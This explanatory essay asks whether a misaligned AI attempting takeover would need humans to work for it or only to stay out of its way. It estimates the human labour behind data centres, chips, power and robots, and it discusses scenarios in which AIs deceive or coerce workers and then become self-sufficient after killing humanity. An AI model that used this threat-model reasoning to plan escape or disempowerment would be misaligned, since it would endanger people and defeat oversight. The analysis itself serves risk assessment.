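# Whether a misaligned AI would need people to act for it, or only not to interfere

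## What is the difference between needing people to act and needing them to stay out of the way?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and the public would reject. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could carry out a takeover, in which one or more AIs gain lasting control over the world's main decisions and resources. Part of the disagreement is about labour. AI programs run on chips that need electricity and repair, and people still do much of the work that supplies both.

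Suppose an AI wants more data centres, the warehouses of chips on which AI programs run. If it used its own robots to pour the concrete and lay the cables, it would only need people to leave the site and the power lines alone. If it relied on people to build the data centres, as they do now, it would also need them to do the work.

A single plan can need people to act at one stage and only to stay out of the way at another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economy in which robots extract materials, assemble more robots, and build factories, power plants and chips. It adds that people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, perhaps with AIs designing the machines and managing the workers.

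### Why very different goals call for the same materials

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives several definitions of misalignment. Some philosophers define it as a fault in an agent's goals, others as unintended behaviour caused by a defect in the system's objectives. On either definition, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad's mild case is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Misalignment also doesn't require malice. The rogue agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) do damage while pursuing their goals, with no ill will towards anyone.

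Such a system would want energy, chips and steel because they make nearly anything else it might want easier to get. An AI that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to make paperclips have different final goals, but both do better with more computing power and both fail if someone switches them off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal as something that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue as a means. Self-preservation and resources are the usual candidates, and Tarsney treats both as forms of power.

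Thorstad doubts that AIs would cause a catastrophe just because power is useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he points out, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a takeover requires showing that AIs would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that the leading arguments do not show this. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

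So the question about human labour is how an AI would get resources on that scale if it did pursue them. It does not describe present systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

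### Taking, compelling and deterring

In "The Diplomacy of Violence," the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), his book about military threats in the nuclear age, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking, or brute force, has to overcome the other side's strength but doesn't depend on its wishes, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. But Schelling writes, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." A strong enough man can drag a horse to water, but he can't make it drink. A policeman can knock a suspect out, but to make him walk to jail, he uses a hold that hurts until the suspect moves.

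In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling distinguishes two uses of threats. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something. Compellence, a word he coined, uses a threat to make someone do something. The side that deters can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely. The side that compels has to start an action, set a deadline, and make the victim believe that complying will stop the pain. It also has to explain what it wants, which is harder than asking to be left alone: "'Leave me alone' is simple; 'Cooperate' is inexact and open-ended."

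For an AI, brute force would mean seizure, such as using its machines to occupy a quarry or its software to take over a computer network without anyone's consent. Deterrence would mean threatening to punish anyone who cuts its power line, and compellence would mean threatening to punish engineers unless they repair it. An AI that needs only non-interference can combine seizure with deterrence, or with fences, spare equipment and secrecy. An AI that needs skilled work done cannot seize the work. It can seize a chip factory, but it still needs the staff, or machines able to replace them, to run the equipment.

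The line between acting and abstaining is not always clear. Schelling observes that even "stop" and "get out" ask the victim to do something, and that a threat meant to end an activity already under way has much of the character of compellence, which is the use of threats to make someone act. If people are already disconnecting data centres, or living on land the AI wants to build on, they would have to change what they are doing to stay out of the way. A workable test is whether what the AI needs would still happen if the people concerned were not there. If it would, as with electricity from a power plant that runs itself, the AI needs only non-interference from them. If the plant needs a night shift, the AI needs those workers to act.

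### What the two sides claim

On the seizure view, an AI would no longer need people to act for it once machines are good enough. If robots can do manual work, and AIs can design and direct the robots, then human workers are only one source of labour, and the AI can do without them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, but they exempt the most capable AIs from this argument because such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*). The dependence could also end gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a possible machine industry in space that at first imports its precision parts and tools from Earth and later makes more and more of them itself.

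The dependence view starts from the fact that people run the power plants, make the chips, and would have to build the robots meant to replace them. A post by the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI could not safely assume it had mastered this work without first testing itself on the whole supply chain, and an AI practising chip manufacture is much easier to notice than one hiding its intentions. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a rogue AI would begin with the same disadvantage as the physicists of the Manhattan Project. They were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, he says, but the politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the uranium, the factories and the money.

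These positions contradict each other less than their holders sometimes suppose, because one describes the situation an AI would eventually reach and the other describes how it would get there. They still disagree about how long that would take and whether people could prevent it. The second question poses a difficulty for the seizure view. As *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues, ordinary robotic industry is visible, and people could attack it before it was finished. An AI building such an industry would need people to work for it and people not to interfere during the same years, and these could possibly be the same people.

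### Work that nobody has to force

An AI could get people to act for it without compelling them, just as most work in the world gets done without threats of violence. Some people would help for pay, some because they thought the AI ought to win, and some because it had deceived them about what they were building or for whom. A great many would help simply by doing their usual jobs. We can call all of this willing cooperation, though a deceived worker is willing only in the sense that nobody is threatening him.

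Routine is the easiest of these to overlook. In a footnote, Schelling mentions a scheme by the political scientist J. David Singer, who asked of any attempt at influence whether the person is already doing what the influencer wants, and whether she is likely to continue anyway. For example, an AI in a data centre depends on the work of the operator on shift at the power station that feeds it, but the AI only has to avoid giving her a reason to stop.

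An AI's instructions can also substitute for workers' skill. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR, Cotra imagines unskilled labourers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that such a society could in theory exist a decade or more before robots can replace people at reasonable cost, if workers were willing, though he hopes people would not put up with it. AI Impacts allows that an AI might enslave or perfectly persuade the people whose skills it lacks, but points out that it would need to do this to all the relevant people across the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few.

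### The minimum human workforce

How many people is that? A little notation helps. Let H be the number of people working, and let Y(H) be the upkeep they make possible in a year, meaning all the repair and replacement that they and the existing machines can manage between them. Let W be the year's wear: the chips that burn out, the transformers that fail. The minimum human workforce, H\*, is the smallest H for which

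Y(H) ≥ W.

If the machines can keep up with wear on their own, then Y(0) ≥ W and H\* is zero, so the AI only needs people not to interfere. If H\* is above zero, the AI needs people to act, but it may not have to force them, because they may work for wages.

H\* depends on how much hardware the AI wants to keep. A smaller set of data centres has less wear to repair each year, so an AI willing to let its hardware shrink might manage with fewer people, or none. An AI that wants to grow needs Y(H) to cover new construction as well as wear. Better robots raise Y at every value of H, which lowers H\*. A head count also doesn't show where the people are or what they know. In Lee's example, machines can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person still has to be at that mine to do the rest, and a thousand spare workers in Taiwan can't help.

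Cotra guesses that maintaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to estimate the number properly and track it, because the difference between a million, 10,000 and 1,000 matters a good deal for judging the danger. If the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

How much H\* limits an AI also depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. An AI could take over even if H\* were very large. Rulers have always depended on other people's work, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them. But an AI that killed everyone while H\* was above zero would lose the people who maintain it, so it would first have to become what Cotra calls self-sufficient, able to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every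 human died. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two populations. In the model, AIs that depend entirely on human upkeep are limited by the survival of the people who provide it, while sufficiently autonomous AIs can keep expanding as the human population declines.

The two outcomes can come one after the other. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had gained control would be under no time pressure, so it could use people for as long as it needed them and dispose of them later. That seems right, but it assumes that the AI would keep control through all the years in which it still relied on people's work.

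A short-lived aim needs no lasting survival at all. Suppose the AI wants to do something that takes T years and does not care what happens afterwards. Let S be the wear that its equipment and spare parts can absorb before they fail. The condition then loosens to

S + T × Y(H) ≥ T × W,

and with nobody working and no robots it holds whenever S is at least T × W. If the stock can absorb two years of wear, a one-year plan needs no maintenance workers. (Adding everything up like this flatters the AI, since one failed part can stop a whole site while the other shelves are full.) AI Impacts compares killing everyone on these terms to murder-suicide and thinks it the lesser worry, since an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to gather power in the first place.

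Even then, T would not be close to zero if the aim were extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy institute RAND, describes his team's study of whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. The team concluded that an AI would have to persuade people to help it. They also found that it would have to keep operating without human support once society began to collapse, because isolated communities would survive the initial attack.

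### Attacking the equipment and refusing to work on it

People who want to stop an AI can interfere by attacking, disconnecting, blocking or dismantling what it uses, or they can decline to maintain it. Either hurts the AI. Two of Schelling's stories show the difference. A landlord who wants a tenant out turns off the water. This is interference, because the water would have kept flowing if he had done nothing. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew. Truman was refusing to keep helping, since the supplies reached the French only because Americans kept handing them over. The French could not do without them and gave way.

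For an AI, an engineer who opens a circuit breaker resembles the landlord, and one who leaves a burnt-out transformer unrepaired resembles Truman. One determined person may be enough to interfere, but refusal works only if many people join in. If N people are able to do the work, a strike deprives the AI of the labor it needs only when fewer than H\* of them remain willing. With ten million capable workers and an H\* of 1,000, at least 9,999,001 would have to refuse.

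Mohseni's bargaining model represents the two kinds of leverage separately. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people, from 0 to 1. A second number, γ, is the damage people can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources at full productivity. Suppose the AI cares nothing for human welfare, and people need 0.3 of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, a share that is also enough to keep them working. If θ is 0.5, the AI can give them slightly over 0.3 and keep almost 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 it would have alone, so the threat of refusing to work protects them. If θ is 0.8, giving people that share leaves the AI with less than it would have alone, and they keep their old standard of living only if γ is above 0.1. If θ is 1, the AI loses nothing when people refuse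 to work, and γ must exceed the full 0.3.

Mohseni expects θ to rise and γ to fall as AI becomes more capable. This is an assumption of the model, not a result, but γ should fall because the same sabotage destroys a smaller share of a larger output. Once H\* reaches zero, a strike has no effect. Cutting a power line would still do some harm, though by then the AI may have many other lines.

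## How much of the work behind AI is still done by people?

People still do part of the work at every stage of the chain that keeps AI running. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by asking how far output would fall if they all stopped work. She writes that in every major sector it would fall by 100 per cent, and that this has always been true. Farming, for example, would probably lose well over 90 per cent of its yield without tractors and other equipment, but it would lose all of it without farmers, because the equipment would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines do different parts of the job.

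Cotra uses the word "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector on their own, however slowly. In the notation used earlier, adequacy means that Y(0), the upkeep that machines can manage with nobody working, is above zero. An AI would need much more than adequacy to do without people, because its hardware would keep shrinking until Y(0) reached the yearly wear, W. Cotra thinks AI production has not reached even adequacy. She uses "AI production" to mean chip plants, the companies that equip them, power plants, and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems.

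### Data centres

Some of the best staffing figures for a large AI data centre come from Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft (2026) has opened what its president calls the world's most powerful supercomputer. Nearly 10,000 construction workers worked on it over two years. Nearly 550 people now work there full time, and the company expects that number to grow. In an earlier fact sheet, Microsoft (2025) said it expected the wider group of data centres it is building in the area to require about 12.1 million hours of construction work, and to provide 2,000 jobs once this phase is complete.

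At 2,000 hours a year per worker, the construction takes about 6,000 person-years, or three person-years for each person who will staff the finished buildings. An AI that only maintained its existing data centres would mostly need the operating staff. One that doubled its data centres every year would need about three builders for every operator, unless machines did the construction.

The only worldwide figures are from an old forecast. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, estimated that data centres needed about 2 million full-time workers in 2019 and would need nearly 2.3 million by 2025, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Report reveals data centre staffing challenge*. These figures cover all data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI. In *Global data center staffing forecast 2021-2025* (2021), the Uptime Institute also doubted that AI and automation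 would reduce the need for staff before 2025. Hiring doesn't seem to have got easier since, as more than half of respondents to the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates.

Software already does much of the work of monitoring servers. Cloudflare's *Autonomous hardware diagnostics and recovery at scale* describes how the internet company automated the detection of failed servers. The company has hardware in 310 cities and 120 countries, and automating the expansion of its sites had already cut the time its staff spent on tedious operational work by 90 per cent. But a person or a machine still has to be on site to pull a dead component out of a rack.

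TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware (pull a part out and push it back in) and cut power to equipment. tbreak calls the gap between moving equipment and repairing it "a human-sized problem." According to Techstrong IT, the robots still need human supervision and can be slower than technicians.

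A research group at Microsoft has gone further on one narrow task, with a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 AI hardware. The robot measured the force against each plug to guide it into the port. The task is difficult because cables bend and overlap, so their arrangement is never quite the same twice.

Digital Realty, Oracle and others were already trying robots in their data centres in 2023, and Microsoft set up a data-centre robotics team that year, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Three years later, companies are still testing robots for repair, which is the hard part. They have a growing reason to persist, because racks of AI chips are much heavier than ordinary ones. Google has mentioned these racks as a particular use for robots.

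### Construction and electricity

A shortage of skilled tradespeople is already delaying the construction of AI data centres in the United States. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that industry leaders increasingly see labour as a constraint on par with chips and power. The people in demand are electricians, pipefitters, welders, labourers and the technicians who install cooling. Google has paid to train electricians, and the electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 new people into the trade.

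Robots now do some of the most repetitive jobs in data centre construction. The floor of a large data centre needs thousands of precisely placed holes for racks and overhead supports, and Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes robots that drill them. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes much bigger machines helping to build the solar farms for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Both jobs, unlike wiring a switchroom, consist of repeating one operation thousands of times on a flat surface or in an open field.

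Once a power plant is running, its control system makes most of the minute-to-minute adjustments. People monitor the plant, inspect and overhaul the machinery, arrange fuel, and repair fallen lines after storms. The number of people needed depends heavily on the type of plant. A nuclear station employs several hundred, while a solar farm may have nobody on site on most days. An AI able to choose its power supply could therefore lower H\*, the minimum human workforce, by choosing solar, though people would still have to make replacement panels.

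Cotra adds that AIs might become able to run and repair power plants well before companies put them in charge of it, in which case too few robots would be in place to do the work. So H\* depends on the machines that companies have installed, and even a very capable laboratory prototype doesn't lower it.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip manufacture starts with high-purity quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn it into silicon wafers, and other factories, called fabs, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the result as a network of industries rather than a single line. Design software, equipment, materials, memory and packaging all have their own specialists, and a fab can't work if it lacks any essential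 kind of machine. The Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be exceptionally pure and chipmakers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

In a modern fab, automatic vehicles on overhead rails carry most wafers between machines, and software decides which batch goes where. The staff maintain the machines, adjust the processes, and find out why too many chips are coming out faulty. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, and ASML had more than 40,000, including designers, managers and salespeople at both companies. ASML ships only dozens of its most advanced machines a year, and its engineers continue to maintain them at the customer's plant.

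Lee's main worry about chips is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. In his conversation with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. He expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks. The remaining jobs are things like fixing a machine that breaks during the night shift, which requires very specific knowledge.

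Cotra replied that automating the Taiwanese engineer's work would be profitable, so companies will train AIs to do it. She added that an AI that learns quickly might not need that training, because it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, pointed out that American efforts to build fabs keep running into a shortage of trained people, which gives companies another reason to automate. Lee agreed that people will push to automate. But he suspected that the expertise America lacks is hard to write down, and he doubted that automating the physical tasks would supply it.

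Nobody has run Lee's experiment, so "decades" is a guess, and an AI that had spent years working alongside the engineers would start from a much better position than his survivors. Lee allows that some AI might by then have all the information that the others need. The profit motive is a weaker reason to expect automation further up the supply chain. Everyone in the industry can see what an automated fab would be worth, but a small firm that purifies one cheap chemical has far less reason to pay for a robot that can run its process, and the fab can't run without the chemical.

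### Mining and transport

Mines have automated some of their most routine work. In the iron-ore region of Western Australia, driverless trucks carry ore out of the pits while controllers monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still repair the trucks, lay explosives and handle unexpected ground conditions. Smaller and older mines have less of this equipment, and the AI supply chain depends on minerals from many mines.

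Transport is less automated than demonstrations suggest. Lee says that ten years ago the self-driving car company Waymo could handle about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Its technology now works, but most taxis still have drivers. Six years before the conversation, Lee also wrote about Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots brought students their lunch at four miles an hour and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects some combination of repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profit margins.

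Both of these machines travel over fairly predictable ground. When a self-driving truck arrives, someone still has to unload it. Cargo ships sail with crews, and people climb telephone poles and enter crawl spaces to reach the fibre-optic cables that link data centres.

### Where would tens of millions of people come from?

Cotra guessed tens of millions in June 2026, and Lee did not object, but neither derived the number. Nobody has yet mapped the chain as Cotra would like. Such a map would show how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, how automated TSMC and the power plants are, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

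The most obvious workers number fewer than she guessed. Uptime's figure of 2.3 million for all data centres, plus everyone at TSMC and ASML, comes to less than two and a half million. The rest would have to come from construction, electricity, mining, transport and the suppliers of suppliers, so the total depends on how far up the supply chain one counts. Collier raised this problem too, saying she finds it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. For example, a power-station engineer may supply both a data centre and a city, and an AI that didn't care about the city would need only part of her work. But it would also need farmers to feed her.

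An AI that only wanted to stay running could drop many of today's jobs, because companies also hire people to grow, to sell things and to comply with the law. Cotra asked whether a population of reasonable size could need millions of bodies, with only thousands of them human, much as nearly automated factories still employ someone to pick things up and put them down. Lee said no, because he thought it would take tens of millions of people even if an AI told each of them what to do through an earpiece. Later in the conversation, he said he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

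His reason, as with the mine in Chile, is that the leftover work is in too many places. Suppose a chain employs 50 million people and machines learn to do 99 per cent of their work. If the rest could all be done at one site, 500,000 people could do it. But it is spread over mines, forests, substations and cable ducts, and a person needed for five minutes a day still has to be within reach. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people working ordinary hours, so however little there was to do, one post in each of Cloudflare's 310 cities would take about 1,550 people for a single company's network.

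Lee's argument is weaker if the AI would accept a smaller economy. Such an AI could abandon most of those cities, concentrate its chips near a few power plants, and have one technician cover several sites. Mines and chemical plants would be harder to give up, because ore has to be mined where it is found. Lee's reasoning therefore implies that an AI would need many people to keep something like the present economy and fewer to keep a smaller one. Neither Lee nor Cotra has estimated that smaller number.

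### How many humanoid robots are there?

Humanoid robots are the machines most likely to take over this scattered work, because they have arms, hands and often legs, and so can use tools and spaces made for people. Estimates of how many have been shipped vary. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports 19,100, a number that ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) attributes to the firm Smart Analytics Global.

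Chinese industry groups count far more. One, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, puts humanoid shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of another group told a Beijing conference in August that China had shipped over 40,000.

| Who counted | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Agibot | Unitree |
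|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechNode | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC, in Koetsier | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance, in ChinaTechNews | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | not given | not given |
| Chinese industry group, in Liao | over 40,000, China only | not given | not given |

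The counts may differ because some count robots when they are built and others when they are shipped or sold. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had to publish its figures to list on the stock exchange. Liao reports from the prospectus that in 2025 the company built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, and that some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. Forecasters also choose which robots to count. Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes, trials before an order, and robots that a maker keeps for its own use, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

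At Unitree, though, the gap between building and selling was only about 9 per cent, while the highest count is nearly double Counterpoint's, so the counters must also disagree about which machines to include. IDC gives lower figures than Counterpoint for both Agibot and Unitree but a higher total, which leaves about 11,400 robots from all other makers, compared with about 5,300 in Counterpoint's count. Perhaps IDC includes more small firms or more machines on wheels. Nobody can check the figure of 40,000 because, as Liao points out, the group did not disclose how it counted.

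The figures for 2025 have the same problem. In *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, written with the Associated Press, Chan (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of just over 13,000 shipped. Robotics and Automation News (2026) gives Counterpoint's estimate of 16,000 installed. Customers can't keep installing more robots than makers ship, so the two firms are counting different things.

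People far outnumber the robots even by the highest count. That count is Counterpoint's, which was over 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. If Cotra's "tens of millions" means 20 million people, there was about one new robot for every 500 of them.

### How many of them do useful work?

Most humanoid robots do not yet work in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19 per cent went to service and guiding visitors, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots. According to HumanoidMegaHub's summary, theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth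 in the third quarter.

IDC's breakdown is similar. Koetsier reports that about 69 per cent of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year before. TechNode's report seems to contradict this by putting "industrial and commercial" uses above 70 per cent. The difference may be mostly one of classification, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance at its entrance counts as commercial.

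A robot in a factory is not necessarily doing a worker's job either, so counting every one as a working robot would give too high a number. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) summarises a study by the research firm Interact Analysis, where Wang is an analyst. Makers produced more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only about a tenth went into real-world use. Most of those were in small trials, funded largely by government subsidies, strategic investments and deals between suppliers. Most of the trials had not got past short demonstrations and small controlled operations.

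Company accounts suggest the same. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to Liao. Its robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts, but on trial production lines. Chan reports that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, which wanted humanoids for power plants, data centres and entertainment. These buyers may have reasons other than profit. A customer in Beijing told Chan about a cleaning service whose robot can sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but comes with a human cleaner.

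Agibot has placed groups of its robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, according to Counterpoint, and Galbot has tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's lines. The American farm-machinery company AGCO has agreed to use humanoid robots from Agility Robotics in a Kansas factory, but not until 2027, HumanoidMegaHub reports.

### Factories with almost nobody in them

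Counts of humanoid robots understate automation, because the most automated workplaces hardly use them. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run workshops for more than 20 years in which robots build other robots, unsupervised and with the lights off, for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the products, program the machines, bring in materials and come when something breaks. In October 2026 the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a warehouse that has more than 90 robots and needed 39 fewer workers. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the robots are three to four times as productive as people.

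These places work because engineers arranged everything in advance for the machines. Parts arrive in the same position every time, and the product rarely changes. Lee thinks most industries will continue this way. He says that for most tasks, a simpler robot that is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid can already do 90 per cent of the job, as long as a person puts a box of parts beside it. Chan says many factories already have robotic arms and may not need many humanoids.

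An AI trying to do without people would have to replace even the last few workers. A factory that has cut its staff from 1,000 to ten has lowered H\* a great deal, but it still stops if the ten stay at home. This is why Lee watches humanoids in particular. Rapid progress in other robots, with few humanoids, would suggest to him that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any automation of the chain as progress and thinks specialised robots could do much of it, though she grants that the last stretch might need humanoids or something more exotic. She expects that automating the many small suppliers as well would require general-purpose robots that can take on new jobs without an engineer redesigning them each time.

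### Bad hands or bad brains?

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Lee blames the robots' bodies, because the human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions with fine control. He says dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she recalls it, Brooks argues that we don't yet have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so there is no data to train the robots on. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot's hand might make up for poor touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars make up for not having human eyes with lidar and radar.

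Microsoft's cable-plugging robot somewhat supports that reply. It gets a plug into a tight socket by sensing force, without anything like a human hand. But it does only one family of tasks, while a technician can also fix a cooling pump.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. One way to test this is to have a person control the robot remotely. If an operator can use the robot to do a job that its own software can't, the body is good enough for that job and the software is the problem. Wang expects remotely controlled humanoids to find the first real commercial uses, in dangerous work and where wages differ greatly between regions. That fits Cotra's view, at least for some jobs. It would also leave an AI dependent on the human operators, unless it could learn to control the robots itself.

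The software has to be reliable as well as capable. HumanoidMegaHub lists a Swiss humanoid that reaches 98 per cent reliability in factories, and a trial at Audi on a task that workers do a million times a day. At 98 per cent reliability, robots doing that task would fail 20,000 times a day, and at 99.9 per cent they would still fail 1,000 times. A person has to fix each failure unless the robot can recover by itself. Wang describes a three-way trade-off in which makers struggle to build a robot that works on its own, does several kinds of task, and is fast and accurate enough to pay for itself. More training data would help, but Eric Guo, who runs the Chinese company AI² Robotics, told Chan that gathering sufficiently varied data could take years.

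Better software would not fix a humanoid robot's short battery life or worn joints. The kind of prototype Lee has in mind might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Wang also lists hardware endurance among the technical bottlenecks, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chan that humanoids are "fragile in operation."

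Repair matters even more to an AI without people, because its robots also wear out and need fixing. If a robot works for 40 hours before something breaks, and fixing it takes 10 hours of another robot's time, the fleet spends a quarter of its working hours repairing itself. If each repair takes more than 40 hours, the fleet can't keep itself running, let alone a data centre. These figures leave out the work of making spare parts, which requires its own factories and staff.

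A large enough fleet of robots could keep working despite frequent breakdowns if repairs were quick. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only 1,000 bodies could use robots that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them. He also thinks humanoid robots could do most tasks if they became very cheap and reliable but stayed clumsy, although we might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

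## Could an AI keep running if people stopped working?

As long as an AI needs some human workers to keep its hardware running, it would start to lose machines once people stopped working. It could lose them over a week or over a century. If the loss were slow enough, the AI might learn to do the missing work before it ran out of machines.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. In his AI Impacts post on this subject, Jeffrey Heninger replies that making the other side lose is not the same as winning, because both sides can lose.

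Heninger's argument starts with electricity, because people run the power plants and replace the grid's many parts as they break. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, also need replacing, and he puts their lifetime at about five to seven years. Only the worldwide supply chain can make new ones, and much of it relies on tacit knowledge. An AI that killed the people who run the grid and make the chips would therefore destroy the system that sustains it.

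Heninger calls this suicide, though he accepts that an AI could potentially work out how to do everything alone. He doubts that it would stake its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it. He points out that most people have good hands and still find these skills hard to learn. The AI could practise first, but people might notice. People might even give it this practice themselves, by asking it to design a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself. Heninger considers that an obviously dangerous request.

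Heninger's argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, and he isn't sure that a powerful AI would have any. But he points out that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

Some readers objected that an AI able to kill everybody in one second would have made itself independent of people beforehand. This comes close to agreeing with Heninger, since the AI would have to reduce the minimum workforce to zero before it attacked. Another reader complained that Heninger had missed obvious partial solutions because he had not tried to see the problem from the AI's side, as something to solve. This reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many.

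### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, has described what some of those partial solutions might look like. In his scenario, every human dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots remotely. The robots look for parts, and whenever they bring back another chip and solar cell, the AI starts another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots out of scrap and repair one another.

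The first robots would not have to be very good. Byrnes mentions fingerless machines that students built for $20,000, which can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. He says competent engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. He expects the robots to find decent GPUs in every house on the street, and hundreds of millions more in big data centres.

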